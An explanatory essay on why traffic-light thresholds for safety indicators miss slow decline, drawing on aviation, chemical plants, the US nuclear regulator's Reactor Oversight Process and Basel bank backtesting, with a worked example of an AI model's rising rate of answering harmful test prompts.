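# Detecting slow decline in safety indicators that are monitored by thresholds

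## What is a safety indicator, and what does a traffic light do with it?

A safety indicator is a number that people measure repeatedly to judge how safe a system is. Airports count runway excursions (aircraft that run off the runway), chemical plants count leaks, hospitals count infections, and AI developers measure the share of harmful requests that a model answers when it should refuse. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the handbook of the United Nations agency for civil aviation, recommends rates over bare counts because the level of activity fluctuates. If air traffic controllers record three altitude errors in July and six in August, when there are twice as many flights, the count suggests a serious deterioration but the rate per flight is unchanged.

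A threshold is a value that an organisation fixes in advance. When a reading crosses it, the reported status changes, somebody has to act, or both. ICAO calls a value that sets off an action a "trigger", and the action may be an evaluation, an adjustment or a repair. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses "tolerance" for the point at which senior managers should hear about a deviation. A band is the range of readings between two thresholds, and every reading inside it gets the same status. A traffic light is a scheme with three bands. In HSE's version, green means "ok", yellow (many organisations say amber) means a slight deviation and red means a large one.

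An indicator can change status without anyone acting on it. If a plant tracks the percentage of its safety-critical maintenance jobs that are overdue, its managers can set the tolerance at zero, so that they hear about even one late job, or they can accept some slippage first. HSE wants the management team to make that choice rather than the person responsible for the maintenance, which seems right because that person has an obvious interest in a generous tolerance. HSE adds that there is little point in collecting the data if nobody follows up when the indicator exceeds the tolerance. International aviation rules are looser. ICAO notes in its online guidance that Annex 19, the part of the civil aviation convention that covers safety management, does not require a trigger level for each indicator, so an airline can track an indicator for years without agreeing which reading would make it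 act.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety specialists distinguish lagging indicators, which measure harm already done, from leading indicators, which measure the conditions that precede harm. At an airport, the number of bird strikes is a lagging indicator, and the frequency of bird-scaring patrols is a leading one.

The border between leading and lagging indicators is blurry. ICAO's manual classes radar detections of birds as a "precursor" type of lagging indicator, even though no bird strike has occurred. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Hopkins (2009) found that neither the HSE guide nor the report of the Baker panel, which investigated BP after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, uses the two terms consistently. For safety-critical alarms, for example, a plant can record the share of tests that staff carry out on schedule, the share of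 alarms that fail in tests, and the number of alarms that fail in real use. A failed test is a leading indicator by the HSE guide's formal definition, but the guide also includes it in one of its examples of a lagging indicator.

Hopkins concludes that the label matters little and that it is more useful to ask whether the events happen often enough to form a rate. A regulator can compute a yearly death rate for a whole industry and try to reduce it. A single site may go many years without a death, so its managers can't use deaths to detect a trend. He advises moving back along the chain of events only as far as necessary to find something that happens often enough to count. ICAO has the same concern about accident counts in aviation, because a year with one accident or none gives no trend to analyse and can leave people confident in a system that is close to disaster.

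Detecting slow decline depends mostly on leading indicators, because it takes many readings, collected before the harm occurs. The share of harmful test prompts that an AI model answers is a leading indicator by the definition above, because an answer given in a test reveals a weakness in a safeguard without hurting anyone.

### The true level and the reading

The true level of an indicator is the value we would get by measuring it endlessly under unchanged conditions. A reading is the value we get from one finite measurement. If we test the same model on two different sets of 1,000 prompts, the two percentages will usually differ a little even though the model hasn't changed. A hospital ward that has four infections in one month and two in the next may have improved, or its true infection level may have stayed the same. The scatter of readings around an unchanged level is called noise.

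In a slow decline, the true level worsens over many readings, and each step is small compared with the noise or the width of the band. The true level can also change suddenly, for example when a valve breaks or a faulty software update goes out, and the next reading may then be far from all earlier ones. HSE treats slow decline as normal for safety systems. It says that most systems and procedures deteriorate over time, and that failures discovered after a major accident frequently surprise senior managers who sincerely believed that the controls were working.

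Small changes are hard to see even when they happen all at once. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of statistical methods for noticing changes in a stream of data, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) plot a simulated series whose average shifts at reading 500 by a tenth of the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely readings scatter). They point out that nobody could find that shift by inspecting the plotted readings. A slow decline consists of many such small shifts, without even a single date at which the level jumped.

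### What a colour adds and what it drops

One advantage of turning a number into a colour is that the people involved agree on the response before the reading arrives, when they don't yet know which department it will reflect badly on. That leaves less room for arguing afterwards that a bad figure is not so bad. NRC's *ROP Framework*, the US nuclear regulator's description of how it uses colour bands to oversee reactors, lists predictability, consistency, objectivity and transparency as aims of the scheme.

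Colours are also quick to read and easy to combine. HSE wants performance data on a single sheet because senior managers are the main users of that data. For a company with several sites, it suggests that the company-level light should turn red if any site is red on the same element. A director can then check a large organisation in a minute or two. However, managers at the next level see only green for a site that is barely inside its green band.

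The colour shows only which band a reading falls in. It doesn't show where in the band the reading sits, so a reading just short of the threshold looks the same as one near zero. It also doesn't show the direction or speed of change, so a series that has climbed for a year gets the same green as a flat one. Nor does it show uncertainty, meaning how far the reading might have differed by chance alone.

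Lean Blog's *Why Red/Green Metrics Make Us Miss Important Signals*, a post by the management writer Mark Graban, gives the example of a call centre whose goal is that no more than 10% of callers hang up before anyone answers. Yesterday 5.6% did, so the light is green. If the rate on ordinary days is between 7.7% and 10.4%, yesterday was unusually good, and somebody should find out why. If the rate ordinarily stays below 3.4%, yesterday was unusually bad, and finding out why is more urgent. The light is green in both cases because its colour depends only on whether yesterday's rate met the goal, not on how it compares with the rate on ordinary days.

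A traffic light ignores earlier readings because its colour depends only on the latest one. Xie and colleagues describe the same weakness in one of the earliest control charts, which plot an indicator's readings against limits based on its own past variation. This early chart compares each new observation with a limit and ignores the ones before it, resulting in what they call "information loss". Methods that also use past observations improve on it most when the change is small.

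Printing the numbers does not fully make up for the loss. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (2017), from the American patient-safety digest AHRQ PSNet, summarizes a study of performance reports to hospital boards in England. According to the summary, the charts and graphs almost never included error bars or control lines. Board members therefore had little means of judging which changes in the figures were due to chance.

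These problems are not a reason to abolish thresholds, because the damage comes when the person making the decision sees only the colour. An organisation can report the colour with the whole series beside it. HSE thinks graphs, charts or dashboards are probably the best presentation, offers traffic lights as an alternative, and asks for important trends to be visible as well as deviations.

### False alarms and detection delay

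A false alarm is a signal that comes when the true level has not changed. Detection delay is the number of readings between the start of a real change and the first signal. Moving a threshold can reduce one only by increasing the other. If the amber threshold moves closer to the normal level, a real worsening reaches it sooner, but ordinary noise also crosses it more often. Moving it further away has the opposite effect.

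Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the simulated series described above. They run it through CUSUM, a control chart that adds up small deviations until the total reaches an alarm value. With an alarm value of 2, the chart signals 60 readings after the change. An alarm value of 1 would detect the change much sooner, but it would also give a false alarm at reading 112, which is 388 readings before the change.

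How bad a delay of 60 readings is depends on how often the readings are taken. Xie and colleagues give it as two months for daily readings and one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second. For an indicator measured monthly, it would be five years.

Statisticians usually measure both false alarms and delay in detecting a change with the average run length, the mean number of readings before a rule signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. If a monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, independently of other months, the average run length with nothing wrong is 20 months. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of an alarm, which can range from an hour of an engineer's time to a halted product launch. An organisation that has just had several false alarms will be tempted to widen the band.

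The trade-off is unavoidable only when the rule and the amount of data are fixed. Larger samples reduce the noise, and a rule that also uses earlier readings gets more information from the same data. Either change can improve one side of the trade-off without worsening the other, though the first requires more testing and the second a more complicated rule.

### Why a light stays green while safety worsens

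Sometimes an indicator measures the right thing and records the worsening, but the band is so coarse that all of the movement takes place between two thresholds. Graban's post includes a real organisation's metric with every reading green. Plotted over time, the same readings show a clear upward shift that can't be seen in the row of green cells.

In other cases the indicator measures the wrong thing. Chemical engineers distinguish personal safety (falls, trips, vehicle accidents) from process safety (escapes of toxic or flammable material). The professional body IChemE warns that nobody can infer a developing process-safety problem from the rate of injuries that lead to time off work. The standard example is BP's Texas City refinery. Before the explosion there in March 2005, its recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in 2004 the rate had improved enough for BP to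 pay the whole workforce an extra bonus. Yet Hopkins, drawing on the official inquiries, reports that incidents in which the plant lost containment of its materials rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP therefore had a relevant indicator that was clearly worsening, but it did not matter to the company, and the bonus scheme did not cover process safety.

HSE suggests comparing leading and lagging indicators to catch mismatches of this sort. If the leading indicators are closely linked to a control and on target, but the lagging indicator for that control is poor, the control is probably ineffective. If the leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is fine, the plant is probably measuring in the wrong place. The comparison requires enough lagging events to count, and a single site has too few catastrophic accidents for that.

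People also adapt by learning where the threshold is and changing their behaviour to stay on the right side of it. Hopkins observes that once a reading has consequences, people have an incentive to manage the indicator itself. A manager whose bonus depends on how many staff complete safety training can shorten the course, and one whose bonus depends on closing audit actions can close them badly. Neither has to lie, so Hopkins distrusts measures of safety activity in pay schemes more than he distrusts failure rates, which are hard to understate without some dishonesty. ICAO likewise tells organisations to consider unintended behaviour when they choose targets, especially where managers' pay depends on the result. An AI developer could similarly lower its model's score on a safety test by training the model on the exact prompts in the test, with little effect on how it treats other harmful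 requests.

These causes need different remedies. Better statistics can help when a band is too coarse, but they would not have helped a Texas City manager who looked only at injuries, because even the most sensitive chart of injury rates contains no information about leaks. Where people have adapted to the threshold, a finer chart may even mislead, because it precisely tracks a number that no longer reflects the danger.

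### A worked series

An invented example lets us compare monitoring rules on the same data. A developer tests a model every month on 1,000 harmful prompts. The prompts are new each time, so the model cannot have been trained on them, and their difficulty stays constant. In the first test, the model answers 1.0% of them, which is also its true rate at that point.

From then on the true rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, which is one more answered prompt per thousand on average. It is 1.1% at the second reading, 1.2% at the third, and 1.0 + 0.1 × (n − 1) per cent at reading n. The readings scatter around the true rate because each month's prompts are a new sample.

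The developer reports green for a reading below 3%, amber from 3% to below 5%, and red at 5% or above. This means that up to 29 answered prompts is green, 30 to 49 is amber, and 50 or more is red. The colour is based on the month's reading because the developer cannot observe the true rate directly.

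## How are thresholds chosen, and how wide does the green band become?

An organisation can set a threshold by estimating how much danger each reading implies and drawing the line where the danger becomes too great. It can also collect readings from many similar systems and draw the line where only a few lie beyond it, or look at a system's own past and draw the line where a reading would be unusual for that system. These methods can produce very different thresholds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used all three since 2000, sometimes on the same indicator, so its Reactor Oversight Process is the main case here.

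### Colours for reactors

The NRC started the Reactor Oversight Process at all commercial nuclear power plants on 2 April 2000. Before that, its senior managers discussed each plant and put the weak ones on a Watch List. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2017) records complaints that these judgements were subjective and varied between regions. A listed plant usually shut down for a year or two, which could cost its owner $250 million to $500 million. Owners therefore had good reason to want numerical thresholds that they knew in advance.

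Each plant now reports a set of indicators every quarter, including unplanned shutdowns, coolant leakage and success in emergency drills. Each reading is rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern, and NRC inspectors rate their findings with the same colours. The NRC then uses the Action Matrix, a table with five columns, to decide how to respond to a plant's combined ratings. A plant whose ratings are all green gets only the baseline inspections that every plant receives. As its ratings worsen, a plant moves along the columns and the NRC adds inspections and other measures. The last column is for unacceptable performance.

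Green results don't accumulate in this scheme, so ten green findings leave a plant in the same column as one. According to the NRC document, the commissioners told their staff in June 1999 to stop studying ways to analyse many minor problems that might be significant together.

The indicator for unplanned scrams, which are rapid reactor shutdowns, shows how the bands work. It is the number of unplanned scrams over the last four quarters per 7,000 hours in which the reactor was critical, meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction. The 7,000 hours represent a year of operation at 80% of capacity. According to NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the indicator turns white above 3.0, yellow above 6.0 and red above 25.0. A reactor with three scrams in 7,500 critical hours has a reading of 2.8, which is green. A fourth scram would raise it to 3.7, which is white.

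### Thresholds from estimated risk

The yellow and red thresholds for scrams come from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. NRC analysts and their contractors raised the scram rate in models of a sample of plants and recorded the change in the estimated frequency of core damage. They put the white-yellow line where that frequency rises by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and the yellow-red line where it rises by 1 in 10,000.

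A threshold of this kind has a clear meaning but can be far from anything a plant will experience. Twenty-five scrams in 7,000 hours is about one every 12 days of operation. NRC staff proposed a lower red threshold in 2005, on the advice of the agency's expert advisory committee, but the threshold was still 25 in the edition that took effect in January 2025.

The method also fails for indicators that have no link to the models, and for some where even large changes to the input hardly change the modelled frequency of core damage. For these, the NRC used legal limits or professional judgement. For the radioactivity of the coolant, which reveals damaged fuel cladding, white begins at 50% of the limit in the plant's operating rules and yellow at 100%. For the share of key emergency staff who take part in drills, the NRC had no past data, so it proposed 80% as the lower edge of green. Some inspectors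 thought this threshold was too lenient to be meaningful.

The success-rate thresholds for those drills were based on poor statistics. NRC staff estimated from inspection reports that plants had failed 51 of 1,410 tasks, a success rate of about 96%. They used the square root of that percentage, 9.7 percentage points, as its standard deviation. One standard deviation below the average was 87%, which they rounded up to 90% for the edge of green, and three below was 67%, which they rounded up to 70% for the edge of yellow. The NRC concedes that the calculation may not be rigorous.

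The standard deviation of a success rate depends on the number of attempts. A plant makes about 120 attempts in the two years that the indicator covers, and the usual formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Three standard deviations below the average would be 91%, not 67%. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that all plants are equally good. Neither is quite true, so the right figure is somewhat larger than 1.7, but it is hard to see how it could reach 9.7. The white band came out far too wide because somebody used the wrong formula and the expert group accepted the result as reasonable.

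### Thresholds from the whole population

The green-white line matters most for slow decline because a worsening plant crosses it first. For scrams and several other indicators, the NRC derived this line from the spread of readings across all plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, supplied charts of each plant's highest recorded value. NRC staff then chose a round number that left about 95% of the plants in green. They preferred this to the average plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants would have raised that figure.

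Using each plant's highest value makes the green band wider than "95th percentile" suggests. About 95% of plants had stayed inside the band even at their worst, so we should expect well under 5% of readings to fall outside it in an ordinary quarter.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel mentioned above, reviewed the plan in early 2000 and recommended that the NRC go ahead, but its members could not agree on the green-white line. *Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2000), the committee's letter of 15 March to the NRC's chairman, gives their separate views.

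Some members thought the thresholds were too high to give early warning of a worsening trend. They argued that most indicators would always be green, so the NRC might learn little from them. People might also read green as good performance, which would give plant owners less incentive to improve.

Other members accepted the choice. They reasoned that industry practice and regulation had produced acceptable performance overall, so the existing range of readings fairly described what was acceptable, and the threshold was meant to identify plants far from the rest. They admitted that this was somewhat arbitrary but considered it good enough for a start.

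Some members also objected to pooling the plants at all. Risk studies had shown that each plant has its own risk profile, so these members wanted to base each plant's threshold on its own record, for example the 95th percentile of its past readings. A pooled threshold is too lenient for a plant that has always been far below it. It is also harsh on the few plants above it, which would turn white without credit for design features that compensate. Their owners would then feel pressure to improve the number. NRC staff agreed that plant-specific thresholds would be ideal but said they could not set them yet. The members replied that plant owners had already proposed plant-specific criteria under a maintenance regulation, and that similar plants could share a threshold.

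Much of this disagreement is about what the threshold is for. Defenders of a pooled 95th percentile wanted it to show when a plant is worse than its peers, and it can do that. It is poorly suited to detecting decline at a good plant, which can lose most of its advantage before it stands out from its peers. Plant-specific thresholds would detect such decline better, but a plant with one scram every two years has too few events to estimate a 95th percentile, and a plant with a poor record would get a lenient threshold.

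Tests on past data had already suggested low sensitivity. The NRC tested the indicator for releases of radioactive effluent on plants that specialists regarded as good or poor at controlling them. Only 4 of the 11 poor performers left the green band, and none of the 6 good ones did. According to the NRC, the indicators as a set could generally separate poor plants from superior ones but were less effective at distinguishing between average levels of performance.

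### What happened to the green band

The critics' prediction that most indicators would be green came true quickly. NRC's *Performance Indicator Program Evaluation*, a staff review for 2005, reports that 1.18% of indicator readings were outside green in 2000, 0.47% in 2004 and 0.34% in 2005. Indicators crossed from green to white 37 times in 2000 and 11 times in 2005. Four of the 15 indicators in the staff's table never crossed in those six years. In the previous year's review, the staff had already concluded that the indicators had not helped identify poor performers early as much as hoped.

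Part of the reason is that plants improved. The thresholds were based on data from 1995 to 1997, and normal operation moved further from them as plants got better. The NRC staff accepted that this explained some of the fall but remained worried about whether the indicators could reveal declining plants.

By 2015 there was a large gap between industry averages and the values at which a single plant leaves the green band. The table compares the two for several indicators, using averages from *Fiscal Year 2015 Results of the Industry Trends Program* (Dean, 2016).

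| Indicator | Plant leaves green above | Industry average, fiscal 2015 | Threshold divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | 3.0 | 0.54 | 5.6 |
| Unplanned power changes per 7,000 critical hours | 6 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Coolant leakage, % of legal limit | 50 | 3.91 | 13 |
| Coolant radioactivity, % of legal limit | 50 | 0.07 | about 700 |

Some of this gap is necessary. One scram moves a plant's reading by nearly a whole point, so a threshold close to the average would turn plants white by chance. But chance can't explain a gap as large as a factor of 700. That gap arises because the threshold comes from a legal limit that plants never approach in normal operation. The NRC dropped a proposed indicator for leakage from the containment building partly because of the same problem. Plants stay so far below the leakage limit that they would rarely leave green.

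Tightening the thresholds proved difficult because the programme is voluntary and changes generally need the industry's agreement. In 2005 NRC staff proposed to base the scram indicator on 7,950 hours instead of 7,000, because reactors were running about 91% of the time. Three scrams in 7,500 hours would then have given a reading of 3.2 and a white light. The industry opposed the change. Its representatives argued that the NRC had considered performance in 1995 to 1997 acceptable, so a tighter threshold would be "ratcheting" plants beyond an agreed level. They added that the NRC should not use indicators as its main tool for detecting decline, since inspectors see much more. The advisory committee had warned in its letter that resistance to changes would grow once the process was running.

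In 2006, the NRC replaced its indicators of safety-system availability with an index that uses each plant's own risk model to measure how much the plant's equipment failures add to the risk of core damage. The index therefore accounts for differences in plant design, but it still compares each plant's reliability with industry-wide baseline values rather than with the plant's own history.

Congress had also become concerned after a large hole was found in 2002 in the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member recalled that NRC inspectors had rated the plant green throughout until then. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then examined the process, and its *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) found that oversight had improved but needed refinement. NRC officials acknowledged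 that they still had to assess whether their latest changes would identify declining plants before a significant event. GAO reported that more than three-quarters of the 103 plants had at some time received more than the baseline inspections. That count covers inspection findings as well as indicators, so it doesn't show how much the indicators contributed.

### A programme for trends, and its end

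From 2001 the NRC also ran an Industry Trends Program, which looked for gradual changes that the colours don't show. NRC's *Industry Trends Program* (2016) describes two tests. For short-term problems, analysts chose a baseline period of at least four years in which an indicator had been roughly constant. They used it to calculate the values that chance alone might produce the next year, and set a "prediction limit" at the 95th percentile. If the industry had not changed, the indicator would exceed that limit in about 5% of years. For long-term problems, they fitted a trend line to the last ten years and investigated any worsening trend that was unlikely to be due to chance.

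These prediction limits were much tighter than the colour bands. For coolant radioactivity, the prediction limit was 0.646% of the legal limit, while a plant stays green up to 50%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the prediction limit applies to an average over about 100 plants, which varies less than one plant's readings. It still shows roughly how much a regulator's thresholds for the same data can differ depending on whether they are based on legal limits or past readings.

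But the programme tracked industry averages, so it could easily miss a decline at a single plant. If one plant out of 100 goes from 0.5 scrams a year to 3, the average rises by only 0.025. And when analysts traced a bad trend to a few plants, they handed the matter back to the Reactor Oversight Process. If those plants had not crossed a threshold there, the NRC would take no further regulatory action, though it might gather more information through its ordinary inspections.

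In the last annual report, analysts dismissed a statistically significant upward trend in safety system failures from 2006 to 2015. Dean, who directed the NRC's reactor office, explained that the ten-year window now began with four exceptionally good years and that the readings had been flat, near their baseline, for the last six. That explanation seems reasonable, but it means the programme did not treat a return from unusually good to ordinary performance as a problem.

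The NRC ended the programme in 2016 to save money. It had used half a staff post and up to $535,000 a year in contracts. NRC's *Industry Trends*, a web page on its history, says that the programme had never led to regulatory action, and that any bad trend would be "self-revealing" or found through other NRC work. The record partly supports this, since the final report found five indicators improving and none of the newly adopted ones getting worse. But a slow decline may reveal itself only through the accident that people were hoping to prevent. Plants still submit the underlying readings, so the NRC could restart the calculations.

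### Fewer inspections, the same indicators

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome. Its staff began with the indicators, hoping to produce a new set with wider coverage, but soon gave up on a wholesale revision. King (2026) reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the industry thought the NRC already had the plant data it needed. The staff turned to inspections instead and planned to review indicators case by case from January 2026.

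On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a smaller inspection programme. Together with cuts made in 2025 and others proposed for security, it reduces baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The case for the cut is that reactors have become safer. King, the agency's executive director for operations, writes that events that could lead to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years, and that scrams since 2020 have averaged about half their level in the first five years of the oversight process. He also mentions a slight rise in scrams in the years up to 2024.

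Fleet-wide figures like these are good evidence that the average plant improved, but weaker evidence that the NRC would notice a single plant in slow decline. In 2005 the industry responded to that worry by saying that inspectors would catch what the indicators missed. Inspectors will now spend fewer hours on inspection, while the indicators are mostly unchanged. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had written in 2000 that any reduction in baseline inspections would require more realistic indicators.

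The NRC is also revising the rules inspectors use to decide whether a problem is more than minor and belongs in a report. Plants must still correct minor problems, but if inspectors document fewer of them, anyone looking for a gradual accumulation will have fewer records to work from. According to the NRC instructions, the commissioners have asked for a review of the new engineering inspections 24 months after they begin.

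### Alert levels from the system's own past

Aviation has a simple version of the method that some of the committee's members wanted for reactors. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, guidance that predates the 2018 edition of the agency's safety manual, sets each year's alert levels from the previous year's readings. An analyst calculates the average and standard deviation of those readings and draws lines at one, two and three standard deviations above the average. An alert occurs if one reading is above the highest line, two successive readings are above the middle line, or three successive readings are above the lowest line.

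The rules about successive readings use some of the information that a traffic light discards. Three readings in a row that are each a little high can cause an alert even if none of them would do so alone. If the true level is constant, the readings follow a bell curve and the analyst knows the average and standard deviation exactly, the three rules together produce a false alarm after about 200 readings on average. That is nearly 17 years for a monthly indicator, but an airline that tracks 20 independent indicators should expect a false alarm about every ten months. In practice the analyst has only the previous year's readings, perhaps 12 of them, so the alert lines may be badly misplaced and false alarms may come sooner.

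These alert levels are based on the previous year's readings, not on a judgement about danger. An airline that had a terrible year therefore starts the next one with lenient alert levels, and a slow decline in safety can raise them. The risk-based thresholds for reactors don't move in this way, so an organisation may want both a fixed limit for danger and a tighter one for detecting change.

For the AI developer in the worked series, the two limits would be far apart. Suppose the model's true rate of answering harmful prompts had been 1.0% for a year before it began to rise. With 1,000 prompts a month, the standard deviation of the readings would be about 0.31 percentage points, so the aviation method's lines would be at about 1.3%, 1.6% and 1.9%. The developer's green band extends to 3%, more than six standard deviations above normal. The developer would therefore report a reading of 2.0%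 as green, even though it would cause an alert under the aviation rules.

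## How long can a worsening system keep its green light?

Without noise, the time a system stays green is the distance to the threshold divided by the rise per month. In the worked series, the model starts by answering 1.0% of harmful prompts and the green band ends at 3%, so the distance is 2 percentage points. If the rate rises by 0.1 points a month, the developer reports 20 green readings. The 21st reading is amber, and by then the true rate has tripled. The 41st reading, more than three years after the first, is red because the rate has reached 5%.

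### What the wait costs

Suppose that users send the model one million harmful requests a month and that it answers them at the same rate as the test prompts. At the starting rate, it would answer 10,000 a month, or 200,000 over the 20 months in which every report is green. Because of the decline, it answers 1,000 more than the initial 10,000 in the second month and 2,000 more in the third, rising to 19,000 more in the twentieth. The total is 190,000 extra harmful answers, nearly twice as many as without the decline when added to the original 200,000.

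The table shows how the wait and the extra answers change with the amber threshold and the speed of decline. The model starts at 1.0% in every case.

| Amber begins at | Rise of 0.05 points a month | Rise of 0.1 points a month | Rise of 0.2 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 months, 95,000 extra | 10 months, 45,000 extra | 5 months, 20,000 extra |
| 3% | 40 months, 390,000 extra | 20 months, 190,000 extra | 10 months, 90,000 extra |
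| 5% | 80 months, 1,580,000 extra | 40 months, 780,000 extra | 20 months, 380,000 extra |

Moving the amber threshold from 3% to 5% doubles the wait but roughly quadruples the extra answers, because the added months have the highest rates. If the rate starts D points below the threshold and rises by s points a month, the number of extra answers is about D²/2s percent of one month's requests. With D at 2 and s at 0.1, that is 20%, or 200,000 answers, which is close to the exact figure.

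The formula also shows that a slower decline does more damage before the light changes. Halving the speed of the decline doubles the time before the light turns amber, and the total damage by then roughly doubles too, even though the slower decline does less damage over any fixed period. A threshold therefore limits how bad the level can get before somebody reacts, but not how long that takes or how much harm accumulates in the meantime.

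Some real bands are wider than the ones in the table. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert the state and breaches of privacy. If a service started with 1.0% of its outputs failing and worsened by 0.1 points a month, it would meet that requirement for 91 monthly readings, or more than seven and a half years. The 90% rule alone would not make the provider act sooner, but a careful provider probably would, because the standard also asks providers to monitor their models regularly and fix problems as they find them.

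### What noise does to the worked series

Readings vary by chance around the true rate, so the first amber light can come before or after the 21st reading. Amber requires at least 30 answered prompts out of 1,000. If the prompts are independent trials, the binomial distribution gives the chance of reaching that number at each true rate. By the 11th reading, the true rate has doubled to 2.0%, but there is still about a 96% chance that every light has been green. By the 17th reading, when the true rate is 2.6%, there is about a 50% chance that an amber light has appeared. There is about a 5% chance that the first 21 readings are all green.

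So noise usually brings the first amber light forward by a few months. But if that light comes at the 17th reading, the 18th has only about a 30% chance of being amber too. The light usually goes back to green, and a manager who looks only at the colours will reasonably conclude that the amber was a fluke.

### The traffic light for banks' risk models

In 1996, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, introduced a traffic-light system for checking banks' risk models. Its designers calculated the system's errors and published them. Many banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose by trading, and supervisors use the results to decide how much capital each bank must hold. Supervisors need to check the models because a bank can hold less capital if its model underestimates the risk.

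The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) rates a bank's risk model by counting exceptions, which are days when the bank lost more than its value-at-risk. Value-at-risk is the model's estimate of the loss that the bank will exceed on only 1% of trading days. A correct model should therefore produce two or three exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions in the last twelve months is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red.

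The Committee has since replaced the 1996 document but kept the same bands. Its *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, calls the middle band amber and sets the multiplier for the capital calculation at 1.50 in green, rising from 1.70 to 1.92 across amber, and 2.00 in red. The supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model. A day with missing figures counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its colour by losing data.

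To find how often a model gets each colour, assume that it has the same probability p of an exception every day and that the days are independent. The probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is then

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Together these make 89.2%, so a correct model is green about 89% of the time.

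The same sum for worse models gives the table below. The green column agrees with the error tables in the Committee's 1996 document, and the other two columns follow from those tables by subtraction.

| True share of days with an exception | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
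| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the intended exception rate is green about 44% of the time, and one with three times the rate about 13%. The Basel Committee nevertheless wrote that accepting green results leads to "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". That is true for models with four or five times the intended rate but not for one with twice the rate. The Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still includes this statement, a few pages after a table that gives the 44% figure as 43.9%.

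Doubling the exception rate from 1% to 2% corresponds to a much smaller proportional error in the monetary risk figure. If trading results follow a bell curve, that figure is about 12% too low at a 2% exception rate and about 19% too low at 3%. The Committee still cared about errors of that size, and wrote that supervisors have a very real wish to tell a model with a 3% rate from one with a 1% rate.

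### Why the Committee accepted the errors

No single threshold could keep both errors small. If supervisors rejected every model with at least one exception, they would reject 91.9% of correct models. If they waited for seven exceptions, they would reject only 1.4% of correct models but accept 37.5% of inaccurate models with a 3% exception rate. The Basel Committee therefore used two thresholds and treated results in the yellow zone between them as inconclusive. A bank in the yellow zone should expect a higher capital requirement unless it can show that its model is sound, and the increase grows with each further exception.

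The Committee also argued that the count is simple and needs few assumptions. It preferred a clear but imperfect rule to one based purely on judgement or one that gave banks no incentive to improve. It asked banks to document and explain every exception. A supervisor who reads the explanations for a green year with four exceptions can learn something that the colour doesn't show.

The case is reasonable for banks, partly because they have a large buffer. The 1996 rules multiplied the model's risk figure by at least three, so a bank whose figure was 12% too low still held a good deal of capital. An organisation that copies the colours without a similar buffer gets the same error rates, but a missed decline will do it more harm.

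The independence assumption is also doubtful. As the Committee acknowledged, an abrupt market change can cause a model to produce several exceptions in a few weeks. This clustering makes the yearly count vary more than the binomial formula implies.

Banks must also test the models of individual trading desks, and the current rule for desks is much looser. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year. By the Committee's figures, a desk whose true exception rate is 5% would pass that test 52% of the time. The rule also includes a test based on smaller losses, which may catch some of these desks.

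### A rolling count reacts late

The calculations so far assume that a model has been equally bad for the whole year. In a slow decline, the twelve-month count also includes older days, when the model was better. Suppose a model's true exception rate starts at 1% and rises steadily by one percentage point a year. The expected count reaches five, the bottom of the yellow band, when the average rate over the past year is 2%. That happens after a year and a half, when the current rate is 2.5%. Even then, the bank has about a 44% chance of being green.

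Newer tests can have a similar weakness. According to *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026), a test that accumulates evidence day by day can take longer to detect that a bank is understating its risk if the bank previously overstated it, because the earlier reports still affect the running total.

Repeated counts catch most bad models eventually. If a supervisor made one separate count each year, a model with a constant 2% exception rate would stay green for two years running 19% of the time. The average run length would be 1.8 years for that model and about nine years for a correct one. The 1996 framework required a count every quarter, which gives more chances to catch a bad model but also to raise a false alarm. Successive counts share nine months of data, so four of them contain much less information than four separate years.

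### A test with 100 prompts

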